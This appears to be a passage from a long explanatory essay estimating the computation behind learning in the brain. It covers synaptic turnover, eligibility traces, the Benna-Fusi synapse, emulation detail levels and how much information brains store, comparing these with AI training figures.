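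The share also depends on which cells the researchers look at. *Pyramidal Neurons in Different Cortical Layers Exhibit Distinct Dynamics and Plasticity* (2017) reports on adult mice that trained on a reaching task for four days. Neurons in layer 5 of the motor cortex formed 7.9% new spines and lost 9.5% of their old ones, significantly more than in untrained mice. Neurons nearer the surface, in layers 2 and 3, had higher turnover, forming 9.9% and losing 10.4%, but training made no detectable difference to these rates.

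Spines that stay in place can still change in strength, and the share that do appears much larger. *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* (2021) measured the receptors on the surface of individual spines in mice that were learning to run on a complex wheel. After the first session, 19.5% of spines had more receptors than at the same time the previous day, and 13.4% had fewer. The combined share fell to 22% with a stricter threshold for what counts as a change and rose to 51% with a looser one. The comparison covered two days, so some of the changes may have been unrelated to the training or may not have lasted.

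### What electron microscopes show a week later

Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, looked for the physical traces of a single memory. They gave mice a foot shock in an unfamiliar box and permanently labelled the neurons active at the time. The label marked about 9% of the main cells in two connected areas of the hippocampus, compared with about 2.5% in untrained mice. A week later the researchers used an electron microscope to reconstruct blocks of tissue from the pathway between the two areas. Each block contained about 200,000 synapses.

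Labelled and unlabelled neurons had almost the same density of spines, and their axons had almost the same density of terminals. Most terminals connect to one spine. Those that connect to several were about 1.6 times as common on labelled axons, which raised the average number of spines per terminal by about 19%. The spines that labelled axons contacted were also about 1.3 times as large as others, and larger spines usually have stronger synapses. None of these differences appeared in mice that explored the same box without a shock.

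If the labelled cells supply 9% of the synapses in this pathway, 19% more connections would add a little under 2% to the pathway's total. This estimate is rough, because the researchers compared different cells a week after the event and didn't watch any synapse change. The choice of what to count still matters a lot, since counthe connections made by the labelled neurons' axons suggests substantial rewiring even though counting the spines on those neurons suggests no change.

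It is also unclear which synapses are eligible to change. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* (2021) reviews earlier evidence that learning strengthens connections specifically between neurons that were active together. If 9% of the cells on each side of the pathway are active and they connect at random, fewer than 1% of its synapses join two active cells. Uytiepo and colleagues instead found that labelled axons changed whether or not the receiving cell had been active, which makes about 9% of the synapses eligible. Even the direction of this change is uncertain for now. Martinez-Serra and colleagues found that terminals with many spines became less common after the same kind of training, though the results may be compatible because Uytiepo and colleagues were comparing labelled with unlabelled axons in trained animals.

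### From shares to rates

Experiments on small patches of mouse brain can show roughly how much the rates of learning events and synaptic events are likely to differ, but they can't give a rate for the whole human brain.

Carlsmith cites a 2005 study in which Zuo and colleagues found that adult mice lost 3 to 5% of their cortical spines over two weeks and formed a similar share of new ones. If a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and replaces 4% of them every two weeks, it makes 4 × 10¹² replacements in about 1.2 million seconds, or roughly 3 million per second. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the brain has 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, about 30 million for every replacement.

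This illustration leaves out changes in the strength of existing synapses. If every synapse instead underwent one lasting change per day, the rate would be 10¹⁴ synapses divided by 86,400 seconds, or about 10⁹ changes per second. Nobody has shown that synapses change this often. In the receptor measurements, about a third of spines changed from one day to the next. If this happened every day throughout the brain and all the changes lasted, the rate would be 4 × 10⁸ per second.

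The table adds three other assumptions. In one part of the cortex, Zuo and colleagues found that only 26% of spines had disappeared after 18 months, far fewer than would have disappeared if a different 4% were lost every two weeks. Much of the short-term turnover must therefore involve spines that come and go. Other researchers have found faster turnover. Science News' *Grown-Up Connections* reports that axons in the visual cortex of adult monkeys lost about 7% of their synapses per week, without any training, and that some mouse neurons replaced 30% of their spines per month, both of which are about 1% per day.

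| Illustrative assumption, for 10¹⁴ synapses | Changes per second | Synaptic events per change, at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every two days of learning add 0.04% of spines that last for life | 2 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 26% of spines disappear over 18 months | 5 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| The brain replaces 4% of spines every two weeks | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| The brain replaces 1% of spines every day | 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁶ |
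| Every synapse changes lastingly once a day | 10⁹ | 9 × 10⁴ |

The assumptions differ by a factor of about 5,000, but synaptic events far outnumber lasting changes in every row. Most of these rates also overestimate the number of learning events, because they include synaptic changes unrelated to learning.

### Why rare changes should be cheap to model

Carlsmith uses this gap to argue that modelling structural changes should add little to the computation needed to match the brain. If modelling each spine replacement took a million FLOPs, 3 million replacements per second would require 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Signalling would require 10¹⁴ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per synaptic event, so modelling the replacements would add only 3%. If every synapse changed once a day, modelling each change would have to take about 86,000 FLOPs to require as many FLOP/s as signalling.

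There are biological reasons to expect lasting changes to be rare. Some of these changes require a cell to build receptors and other machinery, which probably takes far more resources than passing a signal. Memories also need some stability, since a synapse that changed at every spike would soon lose what it had stored. New neurons grow even more rarely, and Carlsmith puts the number at hundreds per day or fewer in the adult human brain. But De Schutter told him that networks of neurons can rewire themselves within tens of minutes, so measurements taken every two weeks could miss many changes.

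The argument seems right, but it doesn't support counting only learning events. Carlsmith concludes that the changes involved in learning add a small amount to a total that already includes all the signalling. Counting only learning events leaves out the signalling and treats the small addition as the whole total. Justifying that would require a separate argument that the signalling wasn't part of what it took to learn.

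### The signals that select the change

The main objection to counting only learning events is that learning probably depends on the signalling this count leaves out. Before a synapse can change usefully, something has to determine which synapse should change and in which direction, and the brain seems to do much of this through ordinary signalling.

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked individual synapses in mice learning a new behaviour. The synapses on each neuron changed according to at least two rules. On the apical dendrites, which extend towards the brain's surface, the synapses that strengthened tended to be active at the same time as their neighbours. On the basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body, they tended to be active when the neuron fired. When the researchers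 stopped neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less and the apical ones were unaffected, so the neuron's firing helped cause the changes in its basal synapses.

UC San Diego's account of the work, *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, presents it as progress on the credit assignment problem, which is how changes at many synapses add up to better behaviour when each synapse has access only to what is happening nearby. Synapse loss is also selective. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* (2024) tracked the activity and structure of synapses in mice for weeks to find out what predicts which ones will be lost.

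AI training also has to work out how each parameter should change, and there the calculation is easy to see. In Kaplan and colleagues' setup, it took millions of FLOPs for each change to a parameter. A developer who reported only the number of updates would leave out nearly all of the computation.

The short-lived spines in the motor cortex may also have been part of a search, in which the mice tried out many new connections and kept the few that helped. If so, counting only lasting changes omits the failed attempts it took to find the successful ones. The short-lived spines could instead be noise, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

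Many of the spikes would have occurred anyway. A mouse on a rotating rod has to move its legs whether or not it is learning, so not all of its spikes should be counted towards learning. But in the experiment by Wright and colleagues, blocking the spikes weakened the learning-related changes, so some of the signalling must count. The same spike can move a leg and help to select a synapse, and nobody has a principled way to divide it between the two.

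A better reply is that the count is meant to measure the result of learning rather than the effort. Suppose one student memorises a poem in 10 readings and another needs 50. They might end up with a similar number of lasting changes, though the second student's brain did about five times as much signalling. The number of learning events is the right measure of how much the poem changed each student's brain. But "what it took to acquire the ability" usually means the effort, most of which the count leaves out.

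Adding the search back in is difficult because it isn't clear how much signalling to include. A synapse that receives one spike per second gets 3,600 in an hour of practice. If one synapse in a thousand then changes lastingly, the brain has handled 3.6 million synaptic events for each learning event. Many of those synaptic events must have been irrelevant to the skill, and no experiment has measured what fraction helped to select the change. Some of the selection may not involve spikes. Carlsmith points out that even if a synapse's weight rarely changes, the chemical variables that determine when it changes may need updating far more often.

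## The case for counting the hidden updating behind learning

A synapse can keep the same weight all day while the calcium, enzymes and receptors inside it keep changing. Some of this chemistry helps determine whether the weight will change later. Counting synaptic events leaves out whatever happens between spikes, while a count of learning events includes only the final result. Some researchers therefore think both counts are too low, perhaps by a factor of a thousand or more.

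### A trace that waits for a reward

The best reason to expect hidden updating is that rewards come late. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, give the example of a baby reaching for a bottle of milk. Each attempt takes about a second, and only the third succeeds. By the time the baby gets the milk, the spikes that produced the successful movement have ended, so something has to mark the synapses that took part.

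The proposed mark is an eligibility trace, a temporary chemical state that forms when a spike arrives at a synapse while the receiving neuron is active. The trace doesn't alter the weight. It allows the weight to change if a third signal, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives before the trace fades. A simple version needs two equations:

de/dt = η · x · g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e · M

Here e is the trace and w is the weight. x is the sending neuron's activity, g(y) depends on the state of the receiving neuron, and η sets the speed of learning. The trace falls to about 37% of its starting value in time τ. M is the third signal. It might be positive when a reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse, so the same trace can strengthen or weaken the synapse.

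Suppose a synapse has a weight of 0.3 millivolts and τ is one second. A spike arrives while the receiving neuron is active, which raises the trace from 0 to 1. After one second, the trace has decayed to 0.37. If a brief dopamine signal with a total strength of 0.1 millivolts arrives at that point, the weight rises by 0.037, to 0.337. If the dopamine arrives after four seconds instead, the trace has decayed to 0.018 and the weight rises by only 0.002. If no dopamine arrives, the weight stays at 0.3, and the count of learning events would be zero even though the trace rose and fell.

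Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the rule in which the order of two spikes determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, also needs a hidden variable, because the synapse has to retain some effect of the first spike until the second occurs. Gerstner and colleagues treat the standard models of this rule as special cases of the first equation, in which the trace turns into a weight change immediately, without a third signal. This makes the rule simpler but less useful, because according to *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026), spike timing alone isn't enough for a network to learn tasks from examples with known answers.

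Theorists predicted that traces for learning simple actions should last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds. A much shorter trace would be gone before the milk arrived, and a much longer one would reinforce the two failed attempts almost as strongly as the successful one. Experiments in the 2010s gave the first evidence of how long real traces last:

- In the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, Yagishita and colleagues paired input to single spines with firing of the receiving neuron. The spines grew if dopamine came during the pairing or up to about a second after it, but not if it came four seconds after.
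- In the cortex, He and colleagues found that noradrenaline could strengthen synapses up to 5 seconds after the pairing but not after 10. Serotonin could weaken them after 2.5 seconds but not after 5, which suggests two separate traces.
- In the hippocampus, Brzosko and colleagues found that dopamine still had an effect after a minute. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that this trace helps to stabilise memories and plays no part in learning from rewards.

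In all of these experiments, the researchers inferred the trace from the delays that worked instead of measuring it directly. Most used tissue slices and many repeated pairings. Still, something at the synapse must have lasted through the delay. In the striatum, a plausible candidate is an enzyme called CaMKII, whose activity rose inside the spine and fell again over roughly the same period.

### The Benna-Fusi synapse

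Eligibility traces select a change, and other hidden variables may protect it afterward. If synapses change easily, new memories soon overwrite old ones, but if synapses resist change, new memories are barely stored.

The number of memories a network can keep depends heavily on the synapse model. With simple two-state synapses that change easily, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. Making the synapses harder to change improves this to the square root, but each memory then stores little information. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) introduces a synapse model in which the number of memories grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses. For a million synapses, the square root is only 1,000, so the new model's capacity could be much larger.

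Benna and Fusi model a synapse as a chain of variables, where the first is the weight and the others are hidden. They compare the chain to a row of beakers connected by tubes, with each beaker twice as large as the last and each tube half as wide. Strengthening the synapse corresponds to pouring liquid into the first beaker. The liquid slowly spreads down the row, and the later beakers then maintain the level in the first.

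In one version of the model, an eighth of the difference between the first two levels flows through the first tube at each step. If an event raises the first level from 0 to 1, after one step it is 0.875, and the second level, in a beaker twice the size, is 0.0625. After two steps the levels are about 0.77 and 0.11, and a trace of liquid has reached the third beaker. The first level keeps falling, but more and more slowly, and is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the elapsed time.

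This design needs few variables because each one changes about four times more slowly than the one before. If the first changed over one second, the fifteenth would change over about eight and a half years.

The model also reproduces some features of human memory, such as the benefit of spacing out practice. But nobody has found such a chain in a real synapse, and a synapse may be too small to hold the variables precisely, since it has only tens of some key molecules. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) suggests that some of the variables might instead be spread across different neurons or brain areas, with neural activity carrying information between them. In that case, some of the "hidden" updating would consist of ordinary spikes, and a count of synaptic events would already include it.

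### Carlsmith's budget for learning

Carlsmith collected rough estimates of the computation that several kinds of learning require, mostly from conversations with experts. The table compares each estimate with the computation required by a network whose weights never change.

| Learning method | How it works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | A weight changes according to the activity of the two neurons, sometimes with a third signal | 3 to 5 FLOPs per update |
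| Gradient descent | The network calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce its error | About 2 times a fixed network |
| Benna-Fusi synapse | Each weight has a chain of hidden variables | 2 to 30 times a fixed network |
| Node perturbation | The network tries random changes and keeps those that lead to reward | Less than 2 times a fixed network |

The factor of two for gradient descent assumes that the backward pass takes as much computation as the forward pass. As a rule of thumb in AI training, the backward pass takes twice as much, so the factor should be closer to three. This makes little difference to a range as wide as Carlsmith's.

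The range for the Benna-Fusi synapse matters more. Kaplanis and colleagues gave AI agents synapses of this kind in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018), and the agents became less likely to forget old tasks as they learned new ones. Each synapse had 30 extra variables, hence the factor of 30, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Carlsmith wasn't sure why the slowdown was so small. Running time and operation counts can differ because a chip may have spare arithmetic capacity while it waits for data.

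Carlsmith settles on 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, the same range as for signalling. He allows that the true figure might be below 1 if the processes are slow enough. Several of the experts he consulted found this range reasonable. The range again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels than synapses.

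### Updating every synapse every millisecond

This budget still assumes that the number of updates depends on the number of spikes. If a synapse's internal state changes continuously, one could argue that a model should update it continuously, or at least in very short steps. Millisecond steps would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, because the model would also have to update the idle synapses that the signalling estimate left out. At 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, the total is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is entirely above Carlsmith's range. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would multiply that total by ten.

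But a continuous change doesn't necessarily need continuous calculation. In the dopamine example, a simulation could multiply the trace by 0.999 every millisecond, which takes 1,000 operations to get from 1 to 0.37. It could get practically the same answer by waiting until the dopamine arrives and working out the whole second's decay in a single calculation, which takes about 11 operations if we allow ten for the exponential.

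Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, tested this approach with a learning rule based on eligibility traces. One version of the simulation updated every synapse at every step. The other recorded the neurons' activity and calculated a synapse's changes only when its next spike arrived. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and three spikes per second, a synapse goes about 3,000 steps between spikes, so the second version can skip many updates.

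The two versions learned about equally well, even though their results diverged over time. The differences were at first little more than rounding errors, but they grew because one extra spike can alter the activity of the whole network. The researchers ran the event-driven method on networks of up to 2 million neurons.

The computation saved depends on the learning rule. A simple decay can be calculated in one step with a formula, but some rules depend on the receiving neuron's voltage, which fluctuates constantly. *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules* (2020) describes one remedy, summarising the voltage history so that synapses can share the result instead of each processing the history separately.

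Updating slow variables less often also reduces the computation a simulation needs. In the Benna-Fusi chain, each variable changes about a quarter as fast as the one before, so a simulation could update it a quarter as often. If updating the first variable takes one unit of work, the whole chain would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on, so even a synapse with 15 hidden variables would take less than 4/3 units instead of 15.

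### davidad's estimate

David Dalrymple (davidad), one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, estimates the brain's computation at about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ synapses. If each synapse receives one spike per second, that is 1,000 FLOPs per synaptic event, ten times Carlsmith's upper figure for learning.

The argument is about learning and memory, and davidad says the estimate would be much lower for inference alone. The chemistry inside cells is too slow to affect what a person does in the next second, which is the usual reason for leaving it out. That justifies omitting it from a model of braking at a red light, but not from a model of learning to drive, because a process that takes a minute can still determine what the driver will remember tomorrow.

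davidad pictures each small compartment of a neuron as having about ten internal variables that interact in complicated ways and change about 100 times per second. Ten variables updated 100 times per second makes 1,000 updates, so the estimate allows only about one FLOP for each. If every variable affected every other, a single step could easily take 100 FLOPs, and the total would be 10,000 per second. On the other hand, the estimate assumes one compartment for each synapse. If ten synapses shared a compartment, it would fall by a factor of ten.

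The shortcuts for eligibility traces might not work if ten variables interact nonlinearly, because there is usually no formula for their values a second later and a simulation has to calculate the steps in between. But davidad's figures for how many variables there are and how fast they change are guesses, and it isn't clear how much of this complexity affects what the brain learns. The experiments on eligibility traces support one or two hidden variables per synapse, with simple decay over seconds, though they don't rule out ten.

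### Hidden activity in the dendrites

A similar argument applies to signalling, because dendrites may do a lot of computation after spikes arrive. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated one cortical neuron with a seven-layer network, which implies about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, 20,000 times davidad's total.

The figure comes from the size of the network. Its first layer takes input from 1,278 synapses over 35 time steps and has 128 outputs, which requires 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add 3.4 million. Carlsmith rounds the total up to 10 million per millisecond and counts each multiplication and its addition as two FLOPs, giving 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.

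Recordings from living animals provide independent evidence that dendrites are very active. Moore and colleagues found that dendrites produced five times as many spikes as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as many during exploration. Many of these local spikes evidently don't make the neuron fire, so a count of the neuron's output misses them.

A network that can predict a neuron may do far more computation than the neuron does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which might take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. As a better test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real neuron a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimate. Paul Christiano, Carlsmith's adviser, was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

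### What a full emulation would take

The more of this hidden activity a model includes, the more computation it needs, with no obvious place to stop. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gives estimates for several levels of detail, which Carlsmith summarises:

| What the model includes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
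| The chemistry of metabolism inside cells | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need to model the brain at a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and metabolism, which would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That range spans a factor of 10 million, and the attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

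*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still treats the level of detail an emulation needs as an open question, despite great progress in recording and mapping brains since the roadmap. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies, and simulations on large computing clusters have approached the scale of a human brain, though with simplified neurons. Experts still disagree about whether an emulation must simulate individual molecules.

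Zanichelli and colleagues also think that memory and the speed of moving data have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. Hidden variables would make both problems worse. Storing ten one-byte variables for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 1,000 terabytes, and the computer would have to fetch each variable whenever it updates it. So even if hidden updating adds little arithmetic, it may make a brain model much harder to run.

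These estimates answer a different question from Carlsmith's. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's outputs and, at a chosen level of detail, their internal causes. Carlsmith requires only that a model match the brain's performance on tasks. A model that learned to ride a bicycle as quickly as a person, but left out the brain's chemistry, would meet his standard without being an emulation of that chemistry.

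### Simulating a part and doing its job

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a transistor to explain the difference between these two questions. Reproducing all of a transistor's measurable properties requires a complicated model with dozens of adjustable parameters, but an engineer who only wants to reproduce the chip's calculations can treat the transistor as a switch. Byrnes suggests that a neuron may likewise be extremely complicated to study but do something fairly simple.

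A laptop needs far more computation to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Carlsmith describes a case in which programmers simulated the transistors of the 6502, an old microprocessor that ran at about a million cycles per second. On a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at only a thousand, so simulating each of its cycles took about a million cycles of the newer computer.

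Some neurons seem to do simple calculations through complicated electrical activity. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think its activity amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying, which a program could do in a few operations. Similarly, the artificial network built by Beniaguev and colleagues ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it imitated.

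Byrnes would therefore divide estimates based on simulating neurons by a large factor, perhaps 100, though he doesn't justify that number. The comparison with transistors can't justify it either, because engineers designed the transistors in computer chips to work as switches, so we know which of their properties to ignore, but nobody has a comparable description of what a synapse is for.

A fair count of the computation behind learning should include eligibility traces, because without them, or something that does the same job, the baby's synapses couldn't connect the successful movement with the milk. But the event-driven simulations suggest that traces add a few operations per spike, not a few per millisecond. The case for counting much more depends on synapses having chemistry of the kind davidad describes, with many interacting variables and no shortcut for computing them.

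Carlsmith says he might raise his estimate if someone showed that simple synapses fail at something the brain can do, such as learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and that a more complex synapse succeeds in a biologically plausible way. The Benna-Fusi model was an argument of this kind, and his budget already includes it. He doesn't think ignorance about how the brain learns is a reason to expect a larger number, because being unable to rule out a larger number doesn't make it the best guess.

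## The case for counting stored information

One could argue that learning should be measured by how much information the brain has stored at the end, rather than by counting events such as spikes, lasting changes or chemical updates. A seven-digit phone number is one of ten million possibilities, so learning it means storing about 23 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The amount is the same however many times the person reads the number and however many synapses change in the process.

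Bits also allow comparisons between things that have no events in common, such as a brain, a book and a hard disk. However, it is difficult to find out how many bits a brain contains.

### From the size of a synapse to bits

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. In electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, they found naturally occurring pairs of synapses in which one axon connects to two spines on the same dendrite. Both spines receive the same spikes and belong to the same stretch of the receiving cell, so if activity determines strength, they should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

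The researchers found 17 usable pairs in three rats. Spine heads in the tissue varied 60-fold in volume, but the two members of a pair were nearly identical, typically varying by 8.3% around their average. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines paired at random.

To convert this into bits, Bartol and colleagues calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into the 60-fold range. They required an ideal observer to identify the right size 69% of the time. With a variation of 8.3%, each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below it, so about 26 sizes cover the range. Choosing one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits.

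The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) describes a follow-up in which some of the same researchers analysed synapse pairs with a method from information theory that accounts more fully for noise. They found 24 categories of strength and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates aren't very independent, since both used pairs from rat hippocampus.

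Both estimates use synapse size as a stand-in for synaptic strength, which is reasonable because the two are strongly correlated. They also infer from the anatomy that paired synapses had the same history, since nobody recorded their activity. An observer who is wrong roughly 30% of the time can't recover the full 4.7 bits.

Reading out a synapse's strength would be harder still for the brain. A single spike can't reveal it because transmitter release is unreliable. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases transmitter for one spike in ten would need about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second, to average out this noise to within 8.3%. They suggest that slow chemistry inside the spine does this averaging when it sets the spine's size.

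### Capacity and content

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. This is the brain's storage capacity. Its stored information is what it has actually learned and can use, which could be far less, just as a hard disk can be mostly empty. The Salk Institute's report that the brain can store ten times more than scientists previously thought is about capacity and doesn't show that people know more than previously thought.

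Even as an estimate of capacity, 59 terabytes may be too high. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper bound, which an observer could reach by reading every synapse directly. A brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes, so theorists study how much a model network can store and then recover. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) calculate the number of activity patterns a network can store and the number of bits per synapse.

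The capacity figure also assumes that the brain stores what it learns in its synapses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) collects evidence against this. For example, most spines in the hippocampus are replaced about every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still remember it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses break down during the process. Cook proposes instead that cells store memories through the way they read their genes, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Still, the dispute is a good reason to estimate stored information from what people can remember, which doesn't require knowing where the brain stores it.

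### Landauer's memory tests

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people store in memory. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took a memory test. The tests had to be sensitive, because people recognise many things they can't recall, and Landauer had to subtract what they could have guessed. Suppose people who have never seen a passage can fill in a missing word a quarter of the time, and people who have read it succeed half the time. Reading the passage doubled their chances, a gain of about one bit for that word.

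The results were no more than about two bits per second of study across very different kinds of material. At that rate, a person awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits in 70 years. Landauer also allowed for forgetting and tried other methods, such as estimating how much information people would need to perform as they do. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

A memory test can only detect what the experimenter thinks to ask about. A reader might also remember the typeface, the smell of the room or how to turn the pages of a stiff book, and Landauer's figure of 125 megabytes would leave those out. That figure is probably too low, though it's hard to see how such details could raise it to 59 terabytes.

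### Ten bits per second

Another approach measures how much information people handle in their behaviour, which Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate at about 10 bits per second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

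The figure includes only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

The rate is also low when people are only taking in information, so slow fingers don't explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in 5. Zheng and Meister also list some faster tasks, including speech at 39 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45, so "10" is a rough middle value. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone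 cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

Other neuroscientists mostly accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on such tasks "airtight" but thought including unconscious processes like walking could give much higher rates. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski later made this case in a published comment. They argued that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles, according to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

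This objection seems right. A cyclist chatting to a friend also makes a stream of small corrections to stay upright, and balancing consists of those corrections. Ten bits per second is a good estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices, but not of how fast the brain as a whole handles information.

The objection is weaker against Zheng and Meister's conclusion about memory, because most of the cyclist's corrections are not stored. They calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Even if every base in the human genome independently shaped the brain's wiring, genes would add only 0.8 gigabytes. The total is about a ten-thousandth of the brain's capacity.

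A large amount of rewiring in the brain can reflect very little information. Zheng and Meister consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. If the kittens saw lines within a 40-degree range instead of the usual 180, learning this perfectly would have added log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example doesn't measure what else the kittens learned, so it can't rule out that people absorb far more than they notice. To fill 59 terabytes in 100 years, a person would have to store about 150,000 bits every second. The eyes supply much more than that, so the senses wouldn't prevent it. The better evidence against it is that nobody seems able to retrieve anything close to that much, including people who train for memory competitions.

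### Byrnes's estimate and its revision

Steven Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, partly by comparing it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Byrnes guessed that developers could compress it to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still contain about 100 times as much as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. By these guesses, a person's knowledge of such things would fit in 1 gigabyte. He thinks this sort of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 gigabytes.

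The factor of 100 is the weakest part of the argument. Jacob Cannell found it implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people are better at working out things they don't already know, which doesn't require a larger store of facts. He also asked what hundreds of extra gigabytes could contain, given that AI models for recognising speech, analysing images or controlling robots can each be compressed to less than a gigabyte.

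As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. Byrnes thought this rate was, if anything, too high, and it is ten times Zheng and Meister's. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, 10 gigabytes is only about 0.001 bits per synapse.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this would take about 3 gigabytes if Peek stored the text efficiently. He thought the total could be much higher, because Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and might have remembered what the pages looked like.

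Peek's books may not justify a tenfold increase. If a book has 500,000 characters and each carries one bit, 9,000 books come to about 0.6 gigabytes. They would be harder to reconcile with the limit of 10 bits per second, because reading them at that rate would take 14 years without a break. The larger figure mainly allows for the possibility that people store a lot of detail that nobody has tested.

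| Estimate | Bits | Bytes | Bits per synapse, for 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, from Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 59 terabytes | 4.7 |
| Byrnes's revised limit on content | 8 × 10¹¹ | 100 gigabytes | 0.008 |
| Byrnes's first limit on content | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 10 gigabytes | 0.0008 |
| Zheng and Meister's limit, including genes | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 gigabytes | 0.0004 |
| Landauer's estimate of content | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes | 0.00001 |

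The figures for content differ by a factor of 800, but even the highest would fill less than 0.2% of the capacity.

### Why the brain might need the extra room

Byrnes made a second correction in 2024. He had been careless about the difference between capacity and content, and hadn't understood why a learner might need much more capacity than content. He now suggests that the brain tracks an enormous number of possible ideas about the world, almost all of them wrong, in case enough evidence gradually builds up for one to be worth believing. AI developers see something similar when they get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

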